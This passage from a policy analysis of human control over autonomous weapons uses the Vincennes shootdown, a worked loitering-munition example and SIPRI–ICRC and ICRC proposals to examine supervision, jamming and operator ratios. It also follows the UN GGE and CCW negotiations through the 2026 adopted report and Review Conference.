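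The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of that description. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team recovered the ship's data tapes and found that Aegis had worked as designed. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily, from 2,500 feet at a distance of 44 nautical miles to 9,200 feet at 22 nautical miles and about 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile. Crew members who challenged the aircraft by radio quoted its rising altitude correctly. Yet in the last minute a petty officer responsible for tactical information repeatedly reported that it was descending, and several others later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which appears on the tapes only after the missiles had hit.

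The officer advising the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". The captain was busy with the gunboats and relied on what this officer told him. The large screens that both men used could not show altitude in real time.

The crew did disregard correct information from the machine, so "under-trust" fits in that sense. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if the system had been his only source. But the term also implies that the crew disregarded the machine because they doubted it, and the adviser's stated reason was trust in his colleagues, not doubt about Aegis. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported at the time that the crew had misinterpreted the computer data. That is doubtful for the altitude, because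 the two men who mattered most do not seem to have read it.

The crew also trusted a machine too much. Early in the flight, an operator received an identification code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment kept interrogating the area around the airfield until someone changed the setting by hand, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system never recorded that code for the airliner, but after the operator received it, several of the people responsible for air defence were convinced they were tracking a fighter. One officer stood up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this.

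A medical team called in by the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment" as a possible explanation for the reports of a descent. People who are sure of what is happening may reject information that does not fit and perceive what they expect. Scenario fulfilment fits the mixture of errors better than under-trust does, because it explains why the crew both accepted the signal and disregarded the altitude. It is still a conjecture, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the investigation had failed to reconcile the reports with the data.

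Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the adviser's last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the issue, because little time was left and an attacker could also have struck from the true altitude. The investigators estimated that about 3 minutes 40 seconds passed between the captain first becoming aware of a possible threat and making his decision.

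The Pentagon's judgement that Iran bore much of the blame may be unreliable, because it was investigating its own officers, whom it cleared of culpable conduct, and had no access to the airliner's recorders. Its findings on altitude are more credible because they contradict its own crew's account.

Unlike in the howitzer case, humans were in the loop throughout, since the captain decided to fire and a crew member authorised the launch. They had three minutes and 40 seconds, about 37 times the 6 seconds that the brigade's operator has for a judgement. People who choose the target themselves, with accurate data and more time, can still kill the wrong people.

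The brigade's operator could make the same error. A soldier whose unit is under fire from howitzers expects to see a howitzer when the alert comes, and the label on the screen reinforces that expectation. Crowe recommended that Aegis display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that it separate vital data from the rest. A similar remedy for the munitions would be to show the operator any evidence against a match, such as a missing barrel or a driver walking beside the machine.

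### How many people to supervise four munitions

One operator cannot effectively monitor the targets, the surroundings and the machine at once, according to Boulanin and colleagues, who would give each task to a different person. They cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for a safe ratio of people to machines:

*N*h = *N*v + *N*p + 1

*N*h is the number of people, *N*v the number of vehicles and *N*p the number of payloads they carry. The extra person is a safety officer. The brigade has four munitions with one payload each, so it would need 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 people.

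Boulanin and colleagues present Murphy and Burke's work as showing that several humans need to oversee an AWS. But Murphy and Burke were writing about robots in new kinds of task. They illustrated their method with urban search and rescue, where people use a robot to see and act in places they cannot enter, and which they considered similar to military operations in towns. Even a more autonomous rescue robot would still need someone to look through it, whereas a loitering munition that finds its own targets is meant to reduce that need.

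It is also unclear whether the formula counts a munition's camera and warhead as separate payloads. If it does, the brigade needs 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 people. With forty munitions and one payload each, it would need 81. Murphy and Burke's broader method is partly meant to find which roles a team can safely merge or automate, so nine is not a fixed legal or technical minimum.

Other research supports using fewer operators. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, estimated how long operators of semi-autonomous vehicles needed to regain awareness and intervene. She concluded that one person could feasibly control two vehicles in the arid and wooded terrain she analysed. At that ratio the brigade would need two operators. Her method suits the problem better than a count of vehicles because it estimates how quickly an operator can respond, which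 determines whether a veto arrives in time. However, a munition in its dive cannot wait for help, as a stuck vehicle usually can.

*Best Practices In Human Operation Of Robotic/Unmanned Vehicles*, a review of research on operator-to-vehicle ratios, first recommends a team of high-ability operators in specific roles. Armed forces have a strong incentive to put more machines under each operator instead, because crews are expensive.

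In the howitzer case, how people share the work matters more than how many there are. If one person watches each munition, two people can handle simultaneous alerts in parallel, and both vetoes arrive after 6 seconds, with 3 seconds to spare. If every veto also needs the safety officer's agreement, which takes another 4 seconds, even a single veto is late. The watchers therefore need authority to veto on their own, while the safety officer follows the operation as a whole.

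Boulanin and colleagues warn that too many people make coordination inefficient, and that dividing roles should strengthen control rather than dilute it. On the *Vincennes*, members of a large team passed a false altitude to one another by voice. A second person is a useful check only if they look at the data independently.

### When the enemy jams the link

Remote supervision depends on a communications link that the enemy has good reason to attack. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that, when interference is unlikely, users could supervise a munition loosely while it flies to its area and closely once it is armed and searching. Against a capable enemy, users have to plan for jamming that makes it impossible to approve or veto an attack.

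An assessor therefore needs to know what the munition does when the link fails. Under types 1 to 3, it cannot strike without a person's decision, so jamming protects the target. Under type 4, engineers must choose whether the munition breaks off its search and destroys itself in a safe place or continues without supervision.

Suppose the enemy has an even chance of jamming the link for the whole search, and that the operator stops 80% of misreadings when the link works. The risk of a strike on a civilian machine is 9% with the link and 38% without it. If the munitions carry on when jammed, the overall risk is about 24%. If they break off, it is about 5%, but half of all attempts against the howitzers then fail.

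This trade-off gives armed forces a reason to want autonomy. Boulanin and colleagues list the ability to keep operating where remote control is not viable among the military advantages of AWS. If a munition breaks off whenever it loses contact, the enemy can protect its howitzers with a jammer, and the brigade will come under pressure to change the setting. The weapon would then have no supervisor for as long as the jamming lasts, though the brigade may see the change as a small adjustment to a supervised weapon.

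If the brigade writes "an operator can veto each strike" in its assessment, it should therefore also state how likely the link is to survive. If jamming is probable and the munitions continue without contact, the users have to be able to justify the attack as though no one were supervising it, and the other types of control have to compensate. A legal reviewer should ask the same of the manufacturer, because engineers decide how the weapon responds to a lost link, or which responses users can select, years before the brigade plans its attack.

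## Choosing a combination of controls for a given attack

A brigade that may lose contact with its munitions has to decide how far tighter limits on the weapon, or a better choice of place and time, can make up for the loss of operator supervision. Boulanin and colleagues offer a model for such decisions, inspired by one that workshop participant Patrik Stensson created. The exercises in Stockholm suggested that no single combination of controls suits every attack, so the model sets out what an assessor should examine but does not prescribe a combination.

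### Weapon, place and people

The model covers the weapon, the environment and the users. For the weapon, an assessor considers its targets, its effects, whether it moves, what its sensors can detect, how complex its software is and how long it operates alone. For the environment, the assessor considers the four properties already described, from predictability to adversarial character. For the users, the assessor considers what they can physically and mentally do in the time available, how well they understand the system and how they divide control among themselves.

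These characteristics matter mostly in combination. The weapon and the place together determine how predictable the effects are, since a target profile that causes no problems over open sea may match a dozen machines on farmland. The operator also has to understand both, and someone who knows exactly how the munitions work may know nothing about the valley below them.

Boulanin and colleagues would have the assessor first examine the weapon and the place where it will be used, then ask whether the operators, and the armed force as an organisation, can exercise the control that the weapon and place require. Suppose an attack on farmland requires close supervision, but the brigade's only trained operator has been awake for 30 hours. The attack still requires close supervision, but the brigade can no longer count on providing it.

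When one type of control is inadequate or hard to apply, the others "may rise in prominence" to compensate. The table lists the main cases that Boulanin and colleagues discuss.

| Condition | What it weakens | What has to do more |
|---|---|---|
| The targets are people | Limits on the weapon and the environment, because a person's legal status can change in moments | Human–machine interaction, possibly to the point of remote control |
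| The weapon operates for a long time | The planning assumptions and the operator's attention | Narrow target profiles, area limits, fail-safe mechanisms and environment controls, with a display designed to keep the operator alert |
| Users cannot easily predict, observe or control the place | Environment controls | Limits on the weapon, and supervision |
| The enemy can jam the link | Supervision | Limits on the weapon, such as the type of target, and a fail-safe mechanism |
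| The attack happens too fast for people to follow | Supervision | Stricter limits on the weapon and the environment |

### How far one control can replace another

Boulanin and colleagues do not say how much of one control is needed to make up for less of another. The howitzer case gives a rough estimate of this trade-off for misidentification. Without an operator, a munition had a 38% chance of attacking a civilian machine over 24 looks. If an operator stops 70% of misidentifications, the chance of a mistaken strike falls from 2% to 0.6% per look, and the risk over 24 looks falls to 13% (1 − 0.994²⁴).

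Removing 70% of the looks would have almost the same effect as stopping 70% of the errors. If the six machines are evenly spread, the brigade could therefore search 15 km² without an operator at about the same risk as 50 km² with one, but it would find fewer howitzers.

The brigade can trade one control for the other only when both reduce the same danger. A smaller area does not protect a crew inside it that surrenders beside its howitzer, because only someone watching could stop the weapon's dive. The two requirements behind the framework also limit what the brigade can trade. Tighter settings can make the effects more certain, but users must still exercise judgement about the particular attack.

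One control may also fail to compensate for another when the same fact weakens both. In the howitzer case, the enemy holds the farmland, so the brigade cannot put up barriers and has more need of supervision, but the enemy can also bring up a jammer, which makes supervision less reliable. That leaves the limits on the weapon, which Boulanin and colleagues doubt would be enough by themselves in most combat. They don't specify when an assessor should give up on finding a combination, but their standard implies that if none available gives the users reasonable certainty about the effects, the brigade has to change the attack, for instance by waiting until the machines have left or choosing a different weapon.

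### Whether every attack needs all three types

The SIPRI–ICRC report is inconsistent about whether users must always combine all three types of control. Boulanin and colleagues write at one point that users would need to combine them "in all foreseeable scenarios", but three pages later that all three are necessary "in most foreseeable circumstances". In their key findings, they write that all three "likely need to be combined in any scenario". They also accept the exception mentioned earlier, that some weapons aimed at objects may not need live supervision.

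Their description of current practice has a similar problem. They write that people directly supervise all existing AWS, but they have just described landmines as arguably one of the oldest kinds of autonomous weapon and pointed out that nobody can supervise them.

The statements could be reconciled by counting user training as human–machine interaction, as the diagram summarising the model does. A weapon that nobody watches could then still have controls of all three types, provided its users had trained with it. But almost every armed force trains its soldiers to use their weapons, so this reading makes the requirement very easy to meet. It also fits badly with the executive summary, which describes the third type as measures that let users supervise the weapon and intervene. More probably, "all" was an overstatement and Boulanin and colleagues can defend only "most".

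In the 2021 follow-up, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac call the question of how states can determine which combination the law requires "a vexed issue". They leave open whether every AWS needs some human–machine interaction, regardless of the weapon and where it is used. They report that some states and experts derive a duty to supervise from the rule on precautions, because users must be able to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

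Other states object that this reading could outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. This objection is weaker than it looks, because someone who fires such a missile at a known target has already judged that target. A stronger objection is that, in defence against fast attacks, a machine may take precautions better than a person who has no time to think, so requiring a person to approve each shot could make the result worse.

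States have continued to argue in the GGE about how much human control is needed. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The SIPRI–ICRC framework does not require constant direct control either, since it accepts supervision with a veto.

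In another United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate argued that people have already made the critical judgement once they have determined the specific target, and wanted to delete a reference to the moment of engagement. The argument is a good one when the weapon is a guided missile, but it does not apply to the brigade, which has determined a type of target and an area but no specific howitzer.

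A reviewer still needs a minimum, and the safest place to start is with limits on the weapon, because Boulanin and colleagues allow no exception to them. Their "most basic requirement" is that designers let users restrict how the weapon operates. The GGE's draft of an international instrument, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), similarly includes limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements among the measures states should take.

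The reviewer should also always require sufficient knowledge of the place where the weapon will be used. The standard of reasonable certainty applies to that specific environment, so even a good weapon cannot meet it if the user's information about the area is out of date. Users do not always have to put up barriers or clear the area, which may be impossible. A trained person who knows about the attack must also decide to launch it, because otherwise the requirement of judgement and intent is not met.

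It makes sense to treat live supervision as required unless the users can justify leaving it out. They would have to show that the weapon attacks only objects that are military by nature, and that they can be reasonably certain no protected person or object will be at risk while it operates. A weapon active for ten minutes against incoming drones over an empty stretch of sea might meet both conditions. The thirty-day roadside weapon would not, because its users cannot know who will be on the road in the third week. This rule is stricter than some states' reading of the law, but it fits most of what Boulanin and colleagues write, and it puts the burden of justification on the people who know the weapon and the place.

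### Three attacks compared

The same model gives very different results for a ship defending itself against missiles, for the howitzer case, and for a weapon that attacks people in a town. The entries for the town assume that the attacker does not control the town.

| | Ship under missile attack | Howitzers on farmland | People in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon | Strong: the target is military by nature, the area is small and the weapon is active only during the threat | Moderate: the target is military by nature, but other machines resemble it and the munitions roam | Weak: no sensor profile captures who is a lawful target |
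| Environment | Strong in open sea, weak near busy air and shipping routes | Weak: the brigade can choose the place and time but cannot keep anyone out | Very weak: civilians live there |
| Human–machine interaction | The crew can switch the system on and off but cannot judge every missile | An operator can veto strikes while the link works | An operator may have seconds to judge a person's behaviour |
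| Result | Probably enough in open sea | Depends on the settings and the link | Not enough for an autonomous weapon |

On the ship, the difficulty is speed. If eight missiles appear 15 km away, travelling at 300 metres per second, they will arrive in 50 seconds. An operator who took 6 seconds to judge each one would need 48 seconds, by which time it would be too late to shoot most of them down. If the missiles flew three times as fast, the operator could judge only two before they hit. The crew therefore has to make its main decision when it switches the system on. After that, it can only watch the engagement as a whole and stop it if something looks wrong.

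The other controls can make up for much of the weakness in supervision, because the weapon needs to attack only objects flying fast towards the ship, it can stay off until there is a threat, and a missile has nobody on board. The remaining danger is that an aircraft or a boat fits the target profile or gets in the way, so safety depends heavily on keeping civilian traffic out of the area. This is fairly easy in the middle of an ocean but may not be in a strait beneath a busy air route. If it is not, the ship has weak control of the environment as well as weak supervision. The crew may still have a strong case for using the weapon, since the alternative could be losing the ship, but they could not be as certain of its effects as in the open ocean.

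The howitzer case is in between, with all three types of control present but none strong. The brigade has time to improve some of them by halving the area, waiting for machines to leave, or giving the operator a longer warning. Whether these changes are enough depends on numbers worked out in the next part.

In the town, the brigade would have no suitable combination of controls. Suppose the weapon attacks people who carry rifles, and that its software classifies each of 200 civilians in a market once, with a 0.5% chance of mistaking each one for a fighter. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. An operator would have to stop about 94% of the mistakes to reduce that chance to 6%, and a town has many more than 200 people.

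Better recognition would solve only part of the problem, because a weapon that identifies a rifle correctly could still attack someone the law protects. A man with a rifle may be guarding his shop, and a fighter who has just been badly wounded may still be holding one.

The remaining controls do not help much. Evacuating the town would leave behind people too ill to move, and it would not protect fighters who surrender. Planners could confine the weapon to a single room for one minute, but they would then almost be choosing the target themselves. Putting a human in the loop, as Boulanin and colleagues suggest for attacks on people, could restore the necessary judgement, but the weapon would then no longer be an AWS.

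The choice of controls depends on the target as well as the place. If the weapon were used against a tank in the same town, Boulanin and colleagues would require limits on area and time, and supervision throughout the attack, because the users could not rely on their planning assumptions among so many civilians. That combination might work against a tank in an empty square, but it seems much less likely to work against a person in a crowd.

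Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe an opposing view, that a weapon could operate without supervision if its users could predict that it would accurately recognise active combatants and spare those who are out of the fight. Its supporters would need evidence that software can recognise surrender and injury in a crowded street, which is far harder than telling a howitzer from a bulldozer. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac ask whether the nature of the target could require supervision whatever the technology can do, and leave the answer to states. The ICRC is firmer, and in November 2026 it again urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target humans, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

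### The howitzer case with a control removed

The brigade has three ways to reduce the 38% risk. It can halve the search area, use software with an error rate of 0.5% instead of 2%, and have an operator supervise the munitions. The smaller area and better software together reduce the risk to 6%. If an operator also stops 70% of the remaining errors, the error rate for each of the 12 looks falls to 0.15% and the risk to 2%.

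The table compares this plan with two that keep the original area and software. If the link fails, the munitions are assumed to keep searching.

| Plan | Link working | Link lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings, operator stops 70% of errors | 13% | 38% |
| Original settings, operator stops 95% of errors | 2% | 38% |
| Half the area, 0.5% error rate, operator stops 70% of errors | 2% | 6% |

The second and third plans look equally safe while the link works, so a reviewer who saw only the figure of 2% would have no reason to prefer either. Without the link, the second is more than six times as dangerous as the third, because its safety depended entirely on an excellent operator.

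It therefore makes sense to judge a plan without its least reliable control. Boulanin and colleagues warn that human supervision is "not a panacea" and that in most situations a supervisor cannot be the only safeguard. Working out the risk without the supervisor shows how well the other safeguards limit it on their own, and avoids having to guess how alert the operator will be. If better software made the operator careless, the third plan's 2% estimate would be too low, but the 6% estimate without the supervisor would not change.

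Averaging the two outcomes also favours the third plan if there is an even chance of jamming, since its average risk is about 4%, compared with about 20% for the second. But to use this method, the planner has to know how likely jamming is, and the enemy decides that. An estimate based on last month's flights could be badly wrong on a day when there is a jammer beside the howitzers.

The test can be too strict, because any control might fail and a commander who discounted each one in turn would never launch an attack. If the chance of losing the link were 1%, the second plan's average risk would be under 3%, and it would be unreasonable to treat the attack as unsupervised. The test is most useful where a control could plausibly fail, especially where the enemy has a reason to make it fail.

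The operator is not always the least reliable control. In the third plan, if the link holds but the new software does no better than the old in that day's weather, the risk rises from 2% to 7%, slightly more than it would without the operator. If instead all six machines turn out to be in the half that the brigade searches, the risk rises only to about 4%. If the brigade has only the manufacturer's word for the 0.5% error rate, but its link is well tested and the enemy has never managed to jam it, the error rate is more doubtful than the link.

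A single problem can disable two controls at once, and the brigade should look for such problems before it counts the area limit, the improved software and the operator as three separate safeguards. Jamming that cuts the operator's link might also disrupt satellite navigation, so that the munitions stray over the whole 50 km² and nobody can stop them. With the improved software, the risk would then be 11%. Thick dust could raise the software's error rate back to 2% and also prevent the operator from seeing its mistakes. The risk would then be 22%, even in the smaller area.

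## What the ICRC and states have kept of the framework since 2020

A reviewer who tells the brigade to halve its search area may have to explain why it must. In 2020 the reviewer could have cited only an analysis by four experts writing in their own names. Since then the ICRC has turned much of that analysis into proposals for a treaty, and states have included some of the analysis's measures in non-binding texts adopted by consensus.

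### The ICRC's proposals of 2021

In June 2021, SIPRI published a follow-up by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (SIPRI 2021), but it did little to raise the framework's legal standing. It left states to settle much of what IHL requires of the people using an AWS and, like the 2020 report, gave the researchers' own views, not SIPRI's.

The ICRC had gone further a month earlier, in May 2021, when it issued a formal position recommending that states adopt new binding rules, with two bans and limits on every AWS that the bans left legal. The ICRC cannot make law, but states have tasked it with promoting IHL, so its reading carries more weight than that of independent experts. The table matches each proposal to the framework.

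| ICRC proposal, May 2021 | Place in the framework |
|---|---|
| Ban AWS whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | The standard of reasonable certainty, turned into a ban |
| Ban AWS that apply force against people | A weapon-parameter control on target types, made absolute |
| Limit the types of target, for example to military objectives by nature | Weapon parameters |
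| Limit duration, geographical scope and scale of use | Weapon parameters |
| Limit the situations of use, for example to places without civilians | Environment |
| Require effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | Human–machine interaction |

The limits closely follow the framework's three types of control, but the bans depart from it. Boulanin and colleagues had left open whether supervision could be enough for a weapon aimed at people. The ICRC concluded, partly for the ethical reasons described earlier, that such weapons should not be autonomous.

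Neither ban would apply to the howitzer attack if tests showed that the munitions were predictable enough. The attack might still breach the limit on situations of use, because six civilian machines are working in the search area. A commander who took the ICRC's example literally would have to wait until the machines left.

In 2022 UNIDIR described the three types of control measure as widely considered practical limits on autonomous weapons. This is evidence that the framework had caught on among experts and officials, but not that any state had accepted an obligation.

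### From the 2023 report to the rolling text

States first agreed on some of the framework's measures in the GGE's 2023 report. The report's list included limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of an operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. These are all weapon-parameter controls. The GGE works by consensus, so no member objected strongly enough to block them.

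The group's next mandate, for 2024 to 2026, was to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), records only provisional agreement, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". It shows what many states were prepared to discuss that winter and should not be cited as an agreement between them.

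The draft divides AWS much as the ICRC does, banning the use of those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and regulating the rest. States "should" ensure human judgement and control by, among other things, restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The limit on the number of engagements corresponds to the framework's control on effects.

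The brigade's plan would already satisfy that list, since it names howitzers, 30 minutes, 50 km² and four munitions. Without an operator, it would still carry a 38% chance of a strike on a civilian machine. Even the roadside weapon could comply, because thirty days is also a limit on duration. The list constrains little by itself because it contains no figures. Its introduction demands more, requiring that the people responsible for the weapon be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. However, "adequately" leaves about as much to judgement as "reasonable certainty" does.

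The draft keeps less of the framework's environment controls than of the other two types. It would have states confine AWS to a defined perimeter and to "military objects" to make harm to civilians less likely. Environment controls have the same purpose, but a planner could meet both of these limits by adjusting the weapon's settings. The draft contains no measures for clearing an area, warning civilians or finding out who is there. Those may have been left to the existing rules on precautions, which apply but do not specify how recent an image of the farmland has to be.

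On human–machine interaction, the draft covers training, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. It also calls for people to be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" for the weapon to have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", and because the draft nowhere requires live supervision, a munition that nobody can contact would comply if it destroyed itself after 30 minutes. Boulanin and colleagues would rarely accept such a weapon without a supervisor.

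One clause goes beyond the ten measures of 2020 by requiring that a weapon be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during use. A munition that learned in flight to accept shorter barrels would in effect rewrite its own target profile, which would no longer be limited to the howitzers the planners had chosen.

### What changed by July 2026

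In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and urged states to keep its detail on human judgement and control. The draft also had a new clause, which the ICRC thought essential, requiring the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, as well as traceable and explainable.

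The December text contained none of those four terms. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants at an online consultation in January pointed out that predictability, reliability and traceability were missing. The chair, or the states advising him, evidently took up the point.

The July draft was weaker on targets, as it did not ban AWS that target people and no longer limited the kinds of object an AWS may attack. The ICRC describes the dropped limit as a restriction to military objectives by nature and cites the December draft as an example. The wording there is only "military objects", which is looser because it could cover a bridge while an enemy column is crossing it.

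To show why the difference matters, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. The ICRC proposed restoring the limit explicitly, as an additional measure for human control.

It also proposed wording for a ban on targeting people. The ban would cover AWS triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The proposal also settles the difficult case of the howitzer crews in the brigade's favour, because a vehicle triggers the munitions and the profile describes a vehicle. The ban therefore depends on what the sensors are set to detect, not on who is killed. This makes it easier for reviewers to apply, though it would not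 satisfy people who object to any machine-selected killing.

Some of the ICRC's arguments for this ban do not depend on battlefield performance, and would apply even if a weapon's software could recognise surrender. Police and other security forces might acquire such weapons, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Armed groups or criminals might also acquire them.

### The last week in Geneva

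The group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Some of the record comes from automatic transcripts, which are unofficial and contain errors. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a record from 3 September, shows the chair introducing a revised draft with a day and a half of the session left.

He had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring AWS that could not comply with IHL. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" in it because that is treaty language, and that "should" might weaken obligations states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to deal with transfers. Switzerland called the draft a possible "landing zone" but warned against diluting it further. Canada, France and South Korea were prepared to accept it as it was.

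The predictability clause that the ICRC wanted to keep faced opposition. In another United Nations transcript, the chair acknowledged that its terms were a problem for some delegations, while others saw them as a crucial condition for lawful use. In a further United Nations record, Singapore's delegate noted that the United Arab Emirates was among those asking what standard of predictability and reliability the clause required. That is a fair question, and the standard of reasonable certainty does not answer it either. Deleting the terms would not settle it, since a commander would still have to decide how much certainty is enough.

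By the evening of 4 September, the chair was recording how the group understood its description of a lethal AWS. According to a United Nations transcript, whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The description also distinguishes a class of targets from a specific group that the attackers themselves have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation.

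In the howitzer case, munitions that may attack any howitzer within 50 km² select from a class of targets, so they fall within the description. If the brigade had found four howitzers behind a wood and launched at those four, it could argue that it had chosen a specific group and that the description did not cover this use. The case is harder if the brigade knows that a particular battery is somewhere in the 50 km² and orders an attack on "that battery". The brigade has named the formation, but the software would select which vehicles to treat as part of it. On the chair's explanation that the system must not do the choosing, this should still count as autonomous, though a state that wanted fewer restrictions could argue otherwise.

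The chair then stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially remaining on the same day. He therefore later dated the adoption to Friday 4 September, while other accounts place it in the early hours of the 5th.

### The adopted report compared with the drafts

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which is the source for exact wording. The comparison below relies on accounts by people who negotiated the report or followed the negotiations. The fullest is the chair's presentation to a preparatory committee the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, published a list of what the negotiators had cut. Türkiye's delegate commented on individual paragraphs just before the adoption.

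| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, from these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful AWS | Bans on use, including where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Bans remain (chair, Human Rights Watch) |
| Manufacture and transfer of unlawful AWS | States shall refrain | Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
| Human role | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement (chair, Türkiye) |
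| Limits on targets, duration, area and engagements | Listed | Chair mentioned measures for exercising control, without listing them |
| Weapon changing its own mission parameters | Not significantly, without human intervention | Clause present hours before adoption (Türkiye) |
| Ethics | Due regard | Deleted (Human Rights Watch) |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References deleted (Human Rights Watch); legal reviews present hours before adoption (Türkiye) |
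| Predictability, reliability | Absent | In the July draft, then deleted (Human Rights Watch) |

Human Rights Watch's list fits the rest of the evidence, with some qualifications. Negotiators cut predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability from the July draft, so comparing the adopted report only with the December text would not reveal the cuts. According to the chair's summary, what remains in their place is a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of an AWS in different circumstances.

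The word "can" weakens this requirement. Under the December text, states were to ensure, through testing and training, that people understood the weapon's capabilities and limitations. On 3 September the chair explained that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the text now required only that it be possible. A munition may be understandable to its engineers even if its operator doesn't know that it confuses drilling rigs with howitzers. Boulanin and colleagues, by contrast, hold that the user must have reasonable certainty.

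Removing design and development from the text matters to the framework because engineers have to build in most weapon-parameter controls years before an attack. Türkiye's comments suggest that the text still covered some steps before use, since it included legal reviews that evening. The chair also described measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle. A procurement official can therefore still cite the report, but with less explicit support than in December.

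The December draft mentioned ethics only briefly. Human Rights Watch says the mention was removed, and nothing in the chair's summary contradicts this. The removal weakens arguments for limits beyond those the law already sets. A reviewer who objects to an AWS that targets people can still rely on distinction and the protection of those who surrender, but can no longer cite the GGE to argue that a machine should not choose whom to kill.

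The December version required human judgement and control to ensure compliance with international law, "in particular IHL". Accounts of the final version differ. Human Rights Watch reports that it covers only IHL, whereas the chair spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is wider because human rights law also applies to some extent during armed conflict. Neither wording would clearly cover police use of an AWS in peacetime, which is one of the ICRC's concerns.

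The change in word order is small but may be important. In "human judgement and control", "human" can describe both nouns, but in "control and human judgement" it describes only "judgement". A government could then argue that software provides the control, much as the blog writer did after the Melbourne round table. Whether negotiators intended this is unclear.

Of the three types, the limits on targets, duration and scope are the most secure, because states had already accepted them in 2023. On 3 September the chair described one of the measures for human control as essentially the 2023 language with clarifications, which suggests that the limits survived at least until then. The 2023 report is the safer source to cite for these limits, and the 2026 wording needs checking before use.

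### What the main parties want

The United States favours national guidelines over binding international rules and sought flexibility in the September text, including on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Human Rights Watch lists the United States and Russia among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

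Russia opposes a treaty but accepts part of the framework's premise. At the preparatory committee, its delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL. But he wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, and he saw no convincing case for further restrictions on weapons that he thought could reduce harm. On this view, an armed force may use as much or as little of the three types of control as it likes.

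Türkiye joined the consensus, but with reservations. Its delegate said the paragraphs containing "must" reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only as far as that state is already bound. Türkiye is not a party to Protocol I, so it holds that the report gives it no new duty to review weapons. The delegate also said the clause on mission parameters allows functions such as navigation and self-protection within limits a person has authorised. She added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

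Russia and Türkiye could therefore support the same report as Austria, which wants a treaty. Austria told the preparatory committee that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted negotiations to start from the agreed elements because it thought another round of discussion would settle nothing.

Support for that course had been growing. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that 42 states were ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. That share, about 55%, would be enough in a vote, but the CCW decides by consensus.

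The ICRC's position is close to that of the states seeking a treaty, but it asks for more than the September text contains. It wants a binding instrument that includes its two bans and the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. On 25 August its president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly called on states to decide in November to negotiate.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

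The GGE had recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse its elements and decide how to continue the work. The conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

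States avoided the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, the conference's president explained, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expected the next two years to clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The ICRC made the same division in 2021.

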